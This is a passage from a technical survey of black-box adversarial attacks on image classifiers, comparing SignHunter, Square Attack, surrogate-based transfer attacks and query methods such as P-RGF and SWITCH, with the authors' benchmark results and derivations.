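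Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly had tuned the three competing attacks on an artificial loss function after getting weak results with the published settings, and they invited others to submit better-tuned versions. Poor tuning would explain these numbers, whereas SignHunter has nothing to tune. The most reliable result in the table is therefore for ImageNet under the $\ell_\infty$ bound, where Bandits worked well and SignHunter still needed little more than half as many queries as Bandits.

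Like a single sign step, SignHunter is weaker under $\ell_2$ bounds because it has to change every coordinate by the same amount. Another attack could use the MNIST bound of 3 to change nine pixels across their full range and leave the rest alone. Under the ImageNet $\ell_2$ bound, SignHunter can move each coordinate by slightly less than 0.01, a fifth of what the $\ell_\infty$ bound allows, and Bandits was more efficient for any target success rate above about 35%.

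### Defended models and the public challenges

Two public challenges, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR10, invited researchers to attack classifiers whose weights the organisers kept secret. Both classifiers had been trained on adversarial examples. The organisers had released the weights by the time of the experiment, but Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used only the classifiers' outputs. They attacked 10,000 test images with up to 5,000 queries each. The table shows accuracy after the attack, so lower is better for the attacker. The white-box runs used as many gradient steps as the challenges' own evaluations, 5,000 for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR10.

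| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best transfer-only entry | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| SignHunter | 91.47% | 47.16% |
| White-box PGD | 89.71% | 45.71% |

On CIFAR10, SignHunter lowered accuracy 16 points further than the best other entry and came within 1.5 points of an attacker with the true gradient. Its successful attacks needed 569 queries on average. The other entries were all transfer attacks that never queried the target, so the comparison shows how much querying helps. It can't show whether estimating signs is a better use of the 5,000 queries than another method. On MNIST, querying lowered accuracy by only 1.3 more points.

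The ImageNet test used a model that had gone through ensemble adversarial training, in which the training data include adversarial examples made on several other models. This defence is aimed specifically at transferred attacks. It held up well against them but gave little protection against SignHunter, which queries the model. In the model's original tests, the strongest transferred attack raised its error rate from 24.2% to 33.4%. SignHunter, with a bound of 0.0625, raised the error rate on a sample of 10,000 images from 26.73% to 40.61% after 20 queries and 90.75% after 1,000. The first 20 queries added about 14 points, compared with 9 for the strongest transferred attack.

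### Square Attack and later comparisons

SignHunter led score-based attacks only briefly. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposed a random search that also keeps nearly every coordinate at $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ but doesn't estimate a gradient or its signs. It starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random sign in each colour channel. At every step, it picks a square at a random position, gives each channel inside it a single random sign, and keeps the change if the margin falls. The first squares cover 5% of the image, about 67 by 67 pixels for Inception-v3, and later squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

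Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the attacks on three undefended ImageNet classifiers with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.05. Each cell again gives the failure rate and the mean number of queries per success.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |

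These figures support SignHunter's advantage over Bandits, and they come from a group with no stake in that comparison. Square Attack was well ahead of both in the same figures. Its median on VGG-16 was a single query, so the random stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded.

Square Attack's design may also help explain why SignHunter works. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested different ways of choosing which pixels to change at each step, always changing the same number and using one sign per colour channel. The attack on ResNet-50 took an average of 339 queries when the pixels were scattered at random, 93 when they formed rectangles, and 73 when they formed squares. They attribute this to the small square filters in a network's first layer, because a compact patch of changed pixels completely covers more filter positions than a thin or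 scattered one does.

SignHunter's blocks are also compact, at least at first. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) describes them as horizontal sections of the image. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly say their attack uses no prior knowledge about the data, but it starts with every sign at +1 and flips whole sections at a time, which works best if neighbouring gradient entries share a sign.

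A rough calculation suggests that SignHunter depends on the gradient's spatial pattern. Suppose the gradient's entries were normally distributed and unrelated to their neighbours. By the block formula, a search that had finished with $m$ blocks would reach a share $\sqrt{m/n}$ of the maximum gain. On an Inception-v3 image, 1,023 queries are enough to finish 512 blocks, which would give 4.4% of the maximum. Taking the signs of a gradient estimate from 1,023 random directions would give about 6.2%. Halving blocks would therefore be the worse method on a gradient with no spatial pattern, so the pattern probably accounts for a good deal of the queries SignHunter saves on real images. If so, the starting vector matters more than the phrase "any sign vector" implies, because a random start would scramble the pattern. The search could also start from a surrogate's gradient signs.

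Later tests found that SignHunter compares best with other attacks when queries are very scarce. Oe and colleagues ran it against 19 ImageNet classifiers, nearly all of them defended, using 5,000 images and a bound of 4/255, about a third of the bound used above. With 100 queries, SignHunter beat the three other existing attacks, including Square Attack, on every model, but with 1,000 queries Square Attack beat it on all of them. On one defended ResNet-50, the extra 900 queries raised SignHunter's success rate from 42.0% to 44.1% and Square Attack's from 40.4% to 46.7%. These rates include images that the model misclassified before the attack, so they overstate the attacks' effect.

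SignHunter may stall partly because of the shape of its blocks. By its thousandth query on a 224 by 224 image, it is flipping strips only a pixel or two high, which should have little effect according to the filter argument. Accelerated SignHunter, a 2022 variant, did worse than the original on all 19 models at both budgets. Oe and colleagues' own attack, which flips signs in patches of similar colour, beat the best of the older attacks by an average of 2.1 percentage points with 1,000 queries.

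The result at 100 queries conflicts with the finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues that Square Attack also leads within the first 200 queries. They used undefended models and a bound three times as large, conditions where Square Attack's opening stripes often succeed without search. The lead in the first 100 queries therefore seems to depend on the bound and the model.

SignHunter can perform very poorly under an $\ell_2$ bound. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, using an $\ell_2$ bound of 2.5 and 10,000 queries. The classifier was still right on 94.9% of images after SignHunter, 32.4% after Bandits and 2.4% after Square Attack. Testing with SignHunter alone would have made the model look robust. Square Attack also did better on the MNIST challenge, where it cut accuracy to 88.25%, but that result is weaker evidence against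 SignHunter because Square Attack ran 50 times on each image with up to 20,000 queries a run, while SignHunter had 5,000 queries in all.

Zheng and colleagues made the widest comparison, benchmarking 29 query-based attacks. SignHunter performed best among the score-based attacks that estimate gradients, and Square Attack among those that use random search. The best attacks overall, however, used a surrogate model as well as queries.

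## How much of the target's gradient a surrogate supplies

An attacker with a surrogate can compute a complete gradient without querying the target. How useful it is depends on how closely the surrogate's gradient agrees with the target's. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, written $c$ below.

### From cosine similarity to correct signs

Write $g$ for the target's gradient and $h$ for the surrogate's, and suppose that each pair of entries $(g_i, h_i)$ behaves like a draw from a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation $c$. The two entries then have the same sign with probability

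$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(c)}{\pi}$$

For $c = 0.1$ this gives 53%, which looks barely better than guessing. The gain is easier to state. Given $h_i$, the expected value of $g_i$ is proportional to $c\,h_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(h_i)\big] = c\;\mathbb{E}|g_i|$$

A sign step made from the surrogate's gradient therefore produces a fraction $c$ of the gain from the target's own sign step. At $c = 0.1$ the fraction is 10%, whereas the $(2p-1)$ formula would give only 6.4%. The formula's figure is too low because here too wrong signs are less common on large entries.

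The last column below converts the cosine into queries by giving the number of random directions an attacker would need, on an Inception-v3 image, to estimate the target's gradient equally well.

| Cosine $c$ | Signs that agree | Share of the gain | Equivalent random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 50.1% | 0.2% | 1 |
| 0.02 | 50.6% | 2% | 107 |
| 0.05 | 51.6% | 5% | 670 |
| 0.1 | 53.2% | 10% | 2,700 |
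| 0.2 | 56.4% | 20% | 11,200 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 50% | 89,400 |

The first row is the baseline for a random sign vector. On an ImageNet image, such a vector typically has a share of about 0.002, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Even a poor surrogate can have a much larger share.

Real gradients may not follow the normal assumption, so the table is a rough guide to scale. For example, if two models' gradients agreed only on a few very large entries, their cosine similarity could be high while only about half their signs matched.

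### Nearly perpendicular gradients and aligned boundaries

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found, on MNIST, that adversarial examples transfer between networks of different designs and between networks trained on separate parts of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this happens because adversarial changes line up closely with a model's weights, and models that learn the same task end up with similar weights. They tested this explanation on MNIST and CIFAR10.

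In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues computed the gradients of three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on 100 ImageNet images. They found that the cosines between different networks' gradients were all "close to 0", and concluded that the gradients are almost perpendicular and that the earlier explanation fails for large models.

Their measurement rules out close agreement between the gradients, but they may still agree enough to be useful. A cosine of 0.05 is close to 0, yet it is about 25 times what a random direction typically gives. Two experiments also suggest that surrogate gradients are better than random directions. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the same images, and the noise fooled the networks far less often than transferred examples did. Cheng and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 and estimated its gradient more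 accurately by combining random directions with the gradient of a ResNet-152 than by using either alone, an improvement that a truly perpendicular gradient could not have provided.

Liu and colleagues could fool a surrogate with a root-mean-square change of less than 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale, but those images transferred poorly. With a change of about 23, the other networks classified only 5% to 39% of the images correctly. If the loss were linear and the two gradients equally long, an attack using a surrogate with $c = 0.1$ would have to move an image about ten times as far to raise the target's loss as much as the surrogate's. The observed ratio is similar, but it doesn't measure $c$, because 23 was a chosen setting rather than the smallest change that transferred, and the loss isn't linear over such distances.

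Liu and colleagues explain transfer by the shape of the networks' decision boundaries. They took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped how each network classified it as they changed it along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The region in which a network still recognised the fish had a similar outline for all five networks. It was also narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so moving the image along one network's gradient took it out of the other networks' regions within a short distance too.

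The same maps show that a first-order account is incomplete. Moving backwards along VGG-16's gradient should make the network more confident in the correct class, and at first it does. Over a longer distance, however, that path also leaves the region of correct classification sooner than the random direction does. Some of the transfer at these distances therefore comes from the networks being sensitive along the same line in both directions. VGG-16's map also has a small hole close to the original image, where only VGG-16 is wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that such holes explain why some very small changes fool one model and don't transfer. These maps are all of a single photograph, so they are better as an illustration than as proof.

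Two of the 2016 conclusions look weaker in later work. First, a shared design seemed to matter little, because images made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than images made on the other two ResNets did. But all five networks were convolutional, meaning they scan the image with small filters. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the 2026 review and benchmark, also includes vision transformers, which split the image into patches and compare them with one another. MI-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 57.9% of images but the standard vision transformer, ViT, on only 14.5%. Second, the high transfer rates of 2016 depended on large changes to the images. The benchmark lets each pixel value change by at most 16, so its root-mean-square change cannot reach the 23 of the 2016 images.

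### Shared features, shared data and smooth losses

Two models' gradients may agree slightly, with a small cosine between them, because the models learned from the same or similar data and so rely on some of the same image features. If so, an attack that damages a shared feature, such as the outline of an animal's head, should work on many models, whereas an attack on a texture that only one model uses should not.

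The best support comes from experiments that change the surrogate but not the target. In the benchmark, the DRA attack first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradient follows the distribution of images in each class. This should make the gradient less specific to that one network. Examples made on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 fooled the 12 other models 85.8% of the time on average, compared with 33.1% for MI-FGSM on the ordinary ResNet-50. The targets were the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from the surrogate's gradient becoming more useful to the attacker.

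Smoothness is the other common explanation. A network's loss has small variations specific to that network, and an attack that follows them gains nothing on other networks. The attack IAA replaces the surrogate's ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, with a smooth version, and it averaged 43.7% on the same 12 models. IAA also rescales some of the network's internal connections, so its gain over MI-FGSM isn't due to smoothness alone.

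Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, tried to put these ideas on a theoretical footing. They treat the surrogates like training data and the target like a test case. Standard results in learning theory limit how much worse a method can do on test cases than on its training data, but those results assume that both come from the same distribution. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer plainly don't. Zheng, Wu and colleagues therefore derive a bound on the attack's expected failure on the target with three parts:

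- its failure on the surrogates,
- how sharply the surrogates' loss changes around the adversarial example,
- how far the surrogates differ from the possible targets in ways that matter to the attack.

The bound explains why fooling the surrogate isn't enough. An attacker can't use it to estimate how likely a given example is to succeed, because its third part depends on target models that the attacker can't inspect. Zheng, Wu and colleagues address this by choosing surrogates with different weaknesses, in the hope that the target resembles some of them.

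### Ways to raise transfer

Taking more attack steps on the surrogate can make transfer worse. In the benchmark, a single FGSM step fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on only 49.2% of images, while ten smaller I-FGSM steps fooled it on 99.6%. But the average success rate on the other 12 models fell from 28.7% to 21.7%, because the extra steps overfitted the perturbation to ResNet-50. Most methods for improving transfer try to prevent this overfitting.

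**Momentum**, which MI-FGSM adds to I-FGSM, scales each new gradient before adding it to the running sum:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

Gradient entries that change sign from step to step largely cancel, while those that keep the same sign build up. The entries that build up are less likely to come from a small local variation in the surrogate's loss.

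**Input transformations** change the image before the attacker computes the gradient. A network given a shifted or resized image behaves a little like a different network, so averaging the gradient over many transformed copies approximates using many surrogates. DIM, the earliest of these attacks in the benchmark, randomly resizes and pads the whole image. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. OPS combines many transformations with random changes to the pixels.

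**Flat minima** are points where the attack keeps working if the image moves slightly. (The attacker's minimum is the classifier's high loss.) RAP looks for such points by solving

$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} L(x' + n,\, y)$$

If the target's loss is a slightly displaced version of the surrogate's, an adversarial example on a broad plateau will probably still work on the target, but one on a narrow peak may not. One attack therefore finds, at each stage, the small shift $n$ that weakens it most, then improves the image under that shift. PGN instead penalises steep gradients, and MEF samples the neighbourhood to estimate its worst point.

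**Ensembles** attack several surrogates at once, usually by averaging their outputs. A short calculation shows why this helps and where it stops helping. Suppose that $k$ surrogates have gradients of equal length, each with cosine $c$ to the target's gradient and cosine $r$ to one another. Their average then has a cosine to the target of

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

With $c = 0.1$, four surrogates with perpendicular gradients reach 0.2, but four with pairwise similarity $r = 0.5$ reach only about 0.13. Adding a near copy of a surrogate helps little.

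The formula also casts doubt on a remark by Liu and colleagues. One-step attacks on their ensemble sometimes failed even on its members, and they suggested that the averaged gradient is almost perpendicular to each member's own. But if four gradients are equal in length and perpendicular to one another, the cosine between their average and each of them is 0.5. It would be near zero only for a member whose gradient was much shorter than the others'.

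The table below compares the benchmark's single-surrogate attacks, which used ResNet-50, with its plain ensemble, which used four convolutional networks. It includes only transformers and defended models as targets because none of them served as surrogates.

| Attack | Method | Four vision transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | None | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 22.8% | 31.5% |
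| DIM | Transformation | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| BSR | Transformation | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| OPS | Transformation | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| RAP | Flat minima | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| PGN | Flat minima | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| MEF | Flat minima | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| Plain ensemble | Four surrogates | 54.4% | 50.4% |

The ensemble more than doubles the success rate of MI-FGSM against transformers, but the best attacks using a single surrogate succeed even more often. Some of the attacks need more computation than others because they average many gradients at every step. The extra computation requires no queries, so it matters little to an attacker limited mainly by the number of queries.

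The figures for defences overstate how well the attacks work, because the benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, even on images the model would have got wrong anyway. One of the five defences, an adversarially trained model, was wrong on about 40% of images under nearly all the weaker attacks, from FGSM to MI-FGSM. Most of that is probably its ordinary error rate. Even OPS raised the figure only to 60.9%.

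Whether a method helps can also depend on the kind of target. TIM, which smooths the gradient to imitate small shifts of the image, raised the average success rate against defences from 31.5% to 37.7% but lowered it against transformers from 22.8% to 18.5%.

Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend weighting an ensemble's members adaptively rather than equally, but their own results give little support for this. Of the four adaptive schemes they cite, three came within a point of the plain ensemble on transformers, and the fourth, CWA, fell to 39.7%. The variety of the surrogates seems to matter more than their weights.

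Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. In 2016, images made on one network led another network to the chosen class at most 4% of the time. One reason may be that, in Liu and colleagues' maps, the plane through the photograph contained at most 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for each network, so an attacker moving along a single gradient would rarely reach the class they wanted. Using an ensemble of four networks raised the success rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%, with larger changes to the image. In the 2026 benchmark, L2T, an attack that learns which transformations to apply, used one ResNet-50 to reach a 73.7% success rate on the four transformers, but it succeeded less than 3% of the time against four of the five defences.

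### The dispute over robust surrogates

If transfer depends on shared features, a model trained to resist adversarial examples might be a better surrogate than an ordinary one. Such a model can't rely on fragile details, so its gradient should point at features that other models also use. Two recent studies appear to have conflicting results on this.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that robust models make better surrogates than ordinary ones. Their surrogates were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small architectures, three convolutional and one transformer. The targets were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of eight larger architectures. They made adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet images with one attack, MIG, which combines momentum with gradients averaged over copies of the image at increasing brightness.

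Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found no reliable link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transfer. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR10 models by how well they withstood a strong white-box attack, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used those ten to attack all the other defended models. Across nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5.

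These results answer different questions, because Awad and colleagues compared robust surrogates with ordinary ones, while the correlation concerns differences among models that are all defended. The correlation is also a weak test. With ten surrogates, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the failure to find a trend doesn't show that there is none.

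Fenaux and colleagues also ran a comparison on CIFAR10 and ImageNet that is much closer to Awad and colleagues'. The table shows both comparisons. A stronger attack appears as lower accuracy in Awad and colleagues' results and as a larger increase in error in Fenaux and colleagues'. The ranges cover the least robust, the median and the most robust of the defended surrogates for each dataset.

| Surrogate and target | Awad and colleagues: accuracy left, ImageNet | Fenaux and colleagues: added error, ImageNet | Fenaux and colleagues: added error, CIFAR10 |
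|---|---|---|---|
| Robust surrogate, robust target | 13.2% | 3.4–4.4 points | 7.2–9.0 points |
| Ordinary surrogate, robust target | 48.1% | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Robust surrogate, ordinary target | 26.6% | 5.4–8.2 points | 14.7–22.2 points |
| Ordinary surrogate, ordinary target | 32.9% | 33.2 points | 71.4 points |

Both studies find that a robust surrogate is better against a robust target, sometimes by a large margin. On CIFAR10, the VNI-FGSM attack added 3.4 points of error on defended targets when it used ordinary surrogates and 17.2 points when it used the median defended one. Most tests of defences have used only ordinary surrogates, so they make the defences look safer than they are.

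The two studies do conflict on ordinary targets, where Awad and colleagues find a small advantage for robust surrogates and Fenaux and colleagues find a very large disadvantage. Several differences in design could explain this, and the most important is probably the size of the change to the image. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against changes of only 2/255 and then attacked with 16/255. In a white-box test, changes of 5/255 reduced the robust surrogates' accuracy to below 9%, so changes of 16/255 could easily fool them. Fenaux and colleagues used 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR10, the standard bounds for testing the defended models they had collected. Within those bounds, many attacks may fail on a strongly defended surrogate itself, which leaves little to transfer.

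The studies also chose their surrogates differently. Awad and colleagues compared two versions of the same architectures. Fenaux and colleagues used the ordinary surrogates specified by each attack's inventors, where available, but picked the defended ones by rank. This may have favoured the ordinary surrogates, but hardly enough to explain a 50-point gap on CIFAR10.

An exception in Fenaux and colleagues' results suggests, as light adversarial training does, that a slightly robust surrogate may transfer widely where a very robust one doesn't. The LGV attack trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before using it. Starting from the most robust CIFAR10 model, LGV added 89.5 points of error on ordinary targets, nearly as much as the 92.5 it added from ordinary surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues think the extra training weakens the defence. However, neither study varied the strength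 of adversarial training while holding everything else fixed.

Awad and colleagues attribute their result to shared features. For a picture of an ostrich, they mapped the pixels that most influenced a robust and an ordinary version of the same network. The robust version relied on the head, body and legs, and the ordinary one on feather texture and background. The maps illustrate this explanation, which is plausible, but don't test it. They also found that adversarial examples from some ordinary models transferred well to larger models in the same family, such as from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201. This suggests that a close match between surrogate and target can make up for a lack of robustness, though an attacker who doesn't know the target can't count on finding a close match.

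### Errors that no surrogate reveals

All these methods improve the average, but for a particular image the surrogate's gradient may still be perpendicular to the target's or point partly against it. When $c$ is negative, a small step along the surrogate's gradient raises the surrogate's loss but lowers the target's, and the attacker sees only the surrogate's loss. The attacker can't infer success on the target from success on the surrogate either. The I-FGSM images fooled ResNet-50 almost every time but fooled ViT only 7.5% of the time.

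Taking more steps doesn't correct the error. When Cheng and colleagues tracked the gradients of ResNet-152 and Inception-v3 through an attack, the average cosine between them fell as the attack went on, which made the surrogate most useful near the original image and less useful later. An attacker can test the finished image on other surrogates and discard it if it fools none of them, but those models may share the first one's error, so only the target's output can show that the direction was wrong.

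## Correcting a surrogate's gradient with score queries

An attacker who sees the target's scores can check a surrogate's gradient with a single query, by moving the image a short way along that gradient and seeing whether the target's loss rises. If the loss falls, the opposite direction should raise it. Several attacks build on this check, and they differ mainly in what they do when the two models' gradients are nearly perpendicular, so that neither direction raises the loss much.

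### Random directions that lean towards the surrogate

Cheng and colleagues call their attack prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (P-RGF). It works like ordinary RGF, except that its $q$ random directions lean towards the surrogate's gradient:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\; v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\; r_i$$

Here $v$ is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and $r_i$ is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to it. The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 1$, every sampled direction equals $v$. At $\lambda = 1/D$, where $D$ is the number of coordinates, $v$ gets no more weight than any other direction.

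The best weight depends on $\alpha$, the cosine similarity between $v$ and the target's gradient. Cheng and colleagues define the error of an estimate as its expected squared distance from the true gradient, once the estimate has the best possible length. They ignore length because the attack uses only the direction. The error is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{D+2q-2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(D+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2 Dq - \alpha^4 D(D+2q-2) - 1} & \text{in between} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{D+2q-2} \end{cases}$$

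When $\lambda^* = 0$, the surrogate's gradient $v$ is no better than a typical random direction, and P-RGF samples only directions perpendicular to $v$. When $\lambda^* = 1$, P-RGF uses $v$ as its estimate and skips the $q$ queries.

For an image with $D = 270{,}000$ coordinates and $q = 50$, the upper threshold is $\sqrt{99/270{,}098}$, or about 0.019. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.02 is therefore good enough to use alone. The table applies the error formula to several values of $\alpha$. Its last three columns give the share of the gradient's squared length that each estimate accounts for.

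| $\alpha$ | $\lambda^*$ | Surrogate alone | 50 random directions | P-RGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.0025% | 0.0185% | 0.0190% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.0100% | 0.0185% | 0.0212% |
| 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.0225% | 0.0185% | 0.0264% |
| 0.018 | 0.079 | 0.0324% | 0.0185% | 0.0328% |
| 0.020 | 1 | 0.0400% | 0.0185% | 0.0400% |

Mixing the two sources never helps much, raising the share by at most about a third over the better source alone. The weight stays below 0.1 for almost the whole middle range and then jumps to 1, so in practice P-RGF mostly either relies on the surrogate or ignores it.

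The formula is optimal only for estimates that average biased samples in this way. An attacker could instead measure the slope along $v$ separately and add it to the slopes along 50 perpendicular directions. At $\alpha = 0.015$, this combined estimate would account for about 0.041%. The difference is negligible for a good surrogate. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the surrogate alone accounts for 1%, and 50 more queries would add less than 0.02 percentage points.

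The attacker doesn't know $\alpha$ and has to estimate it. One extra query gives the slope along $v$, which equals $\alpha$ times the length of the target's gradient. To find that length, P-RGF measures the slopes along $S$ random unit directions $w_s$ and computes

$$\|\nabla L\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{D}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(w_s^\top \nabla L\big)^2}$$

This works because the squared slope along a random direction is on average $1/D$ of the gradient's squared length. Cheng and colleagues use $S = 10$ directions and repeat the measurement only every ten steps, since the length changes slowly. The typical error is about 22%, which matters only when $\alpha$ is close to a threshold. If the slope along $v$ is negative, P-RGF replaces $v$ with $-v$, so it too can reverse a misleading surrogate. By this count, a step takes about three queries when P-RGF relies on the surrogate and more than 50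 when it doesn't.

### What the surrogate saved P-RGF

Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. The $\ell_2$ bound was $\sqrt{0.001 D}$, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Each cell gives the mean number of queries per successful attack, with the success rate in brackets.

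| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 1,309 (97.7%) | 749 (99.8%) | 673 (99.6%) |
| P-RGF, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1,119 (96.5%) | 710 (97.8%) | 635 (98.7%) |
| P-RGF, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 1,021 (97.8%) | 624 (99.7%) | 511 (99.3%) |
| P-RGF, $\lambda^*$ | 745 (98.1%) | 331 (99.6%) | 265 (99.6%) |
| RGF with tiles | 910 (99.1%) | 372 (100.0%) | 429 (99.7%) |
| P-RGF with tiles, $\lambda^*$ | 649 (99.1%) | 250 (99.8%) | 232 (99.6%) |

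The surrogate cut the mean number of queries by 43% on Inception-v3 and by 61% on ResNet-50, which has the same basic design as ResNet-152. A fixed weight saved far fewer queries, although its estimates were probably not much worse. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 gives an estimate almost as good as $v$, but the attacker still makes 50 queries at every step. Much of the advantage of $\lambda^*$ must come from skipping these queries when they aren't needed.

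The rows with tiles use the 50 by 50 grid from the Bandits attack. On Inception-v3 and VGG-16, tiles alone saved nearly as many queries as the surrogate alone. Adding the surrogate to the tiles cut the mean number of queries by a further 29% and 33%, respectively. The surrogate therefore provides information beyond the similarity of neighbouring pixels' gradient entries, but part of its benefit overlaps with that simpler prior.

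The average $\lambda^*$ fell during the attacks, in line with the surrogate's falling cosine. Since the formula rarely gives a weight between 0.1 and 1, the fall probably means that P-RGF stopped relying on the surrogate for more and more images.

The surrogate helped most against a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it, where P-RGF with a smoothed surrogate gradient raised the success rate from 19.5% to 60.4%. The gain may be so large because random resizing adds noise to the slopes estimated from queries but doesn't affect the surrogate.

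### Reversing the whole vector

In its basic form, SWITCH makes no random-direction estimates at all. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, describe a loop that needs one or two queries per step:

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current image. Keep only its signs under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, or scale it to length 1 under an $\ell_2$ bound.
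2. Step along it and query the target. Accept the step unless the loss has fallen.
3. If the loss has fallen, go back, step the same distance the other way and query again.
4. If both steps lower the loss, take the one that lowers it less.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, SWITCH takes a sign for every coordinate from the surrogate's gradient and uses the target's score to decide whether to keep all the signs or flip them all.

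Ma and colleagues justify the reversal by assuming that the loss is nearly linear around the image. Including its curvature shows when the reversal fails. For a step of length $\eta$,

$$L(x \pm \eta v) \approx L(x) \pm \eta\,\alpha\,\|\nabla L\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature along $v$. Both directions lower the loss only if $\kappa$ is negative and $|\alpha|\,\|\nabla L\|_2$ is smaller than $\eta|\kappa|/2$. A weak surrogate and a long step both make this more likely.

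In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_2$ bound, SWITCH reversed the gradient in 56% to 62% of steps, depending on the target model, and the reversed step raised the loss in 60% to 69% of those cases. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it reversed the gradient more often, in 73% to 84% of steps, but the reversed step raised the loss only 47% to 67% of the time.

The surrogate is more useful than these figures suggest. A random direction would also need reversing about half the time, but the figures count every step of every attack, so an attack that runs for thousands of queries contributes far more steps than one that succeeds after ten. The measured cosines are more informative. Against one CIFAR-10 network, eight surrogates had average cosines between 0.11 and 0.24, while random directions averaged 0.026. SWITCH succeeded on 96% to 99% of images with surrogates, using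 48 to 147 queries on average, compared with 82% and 751 queries with random directions.

A surrogate's cosine only loosely predicted how many queries it would need. The four surrogates with the highest cosines needed 77 queries on average and the four with the lowest needed 115, but the best result came from a surrogate whose cosine was in the middle of the range.

The next table shows how much the reversal adds on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. The attacks were untargeted, with perturbations bounded by 2 in $\ell_2$ norm or 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ norm. Each cell gives the success rate and then the mean number of queries, both averaged over three target networks. Each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries.

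| Attack | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradient, never reversed | 19.8%, 8,115 | 38.7%, 6,416 |
| SWITCH | 97.5%, 499 | 88.1%, 1,573 |
| SWITCH with RGF | 98.2%, 1,576 | 95.1%, 1,793 |
| P-RGF | 96.1%, 2,072 | 88.1%, 2,363 |
| SignHunter | 95.0%, 1,471 | 99.0%, 528 |
| Square Attack | 94.8%, 1,468 | 99.7%, 344 |

Under the $\ell_2$ bound, the option to reverse raised the success rate from about 20% to 97.5%. SWITCH also needed about a quarter as many queries as P-RGF with the same surrogate. These figures come from SWITCH's inventors, but one of them, Cheng, is also P-RGF's first author, so unfamiliarity with the older attack is unlikely to have skewed the comparison.

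The ranking is very different under the $\ell_\infty$ bound. SignHunter and Square Attack, which use no surrogate, fail less often than SWITCH and use at most about a third as many queries. Step size may be part of the reason, because SWITCH moved each coordinate by about a tenth of the bound per step, while SignHunter moves each coordinate by the full bound from its first query.

The version with RGF uses 50 queries on a random-direction estimate whenever both signs fail. On TinyImageNet's small images, this raises the success rate by seven points under $\ell_\infty$ but by less than one under $\ell_2$, where it triples the number of queries.

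### Better directions from the same surrogate

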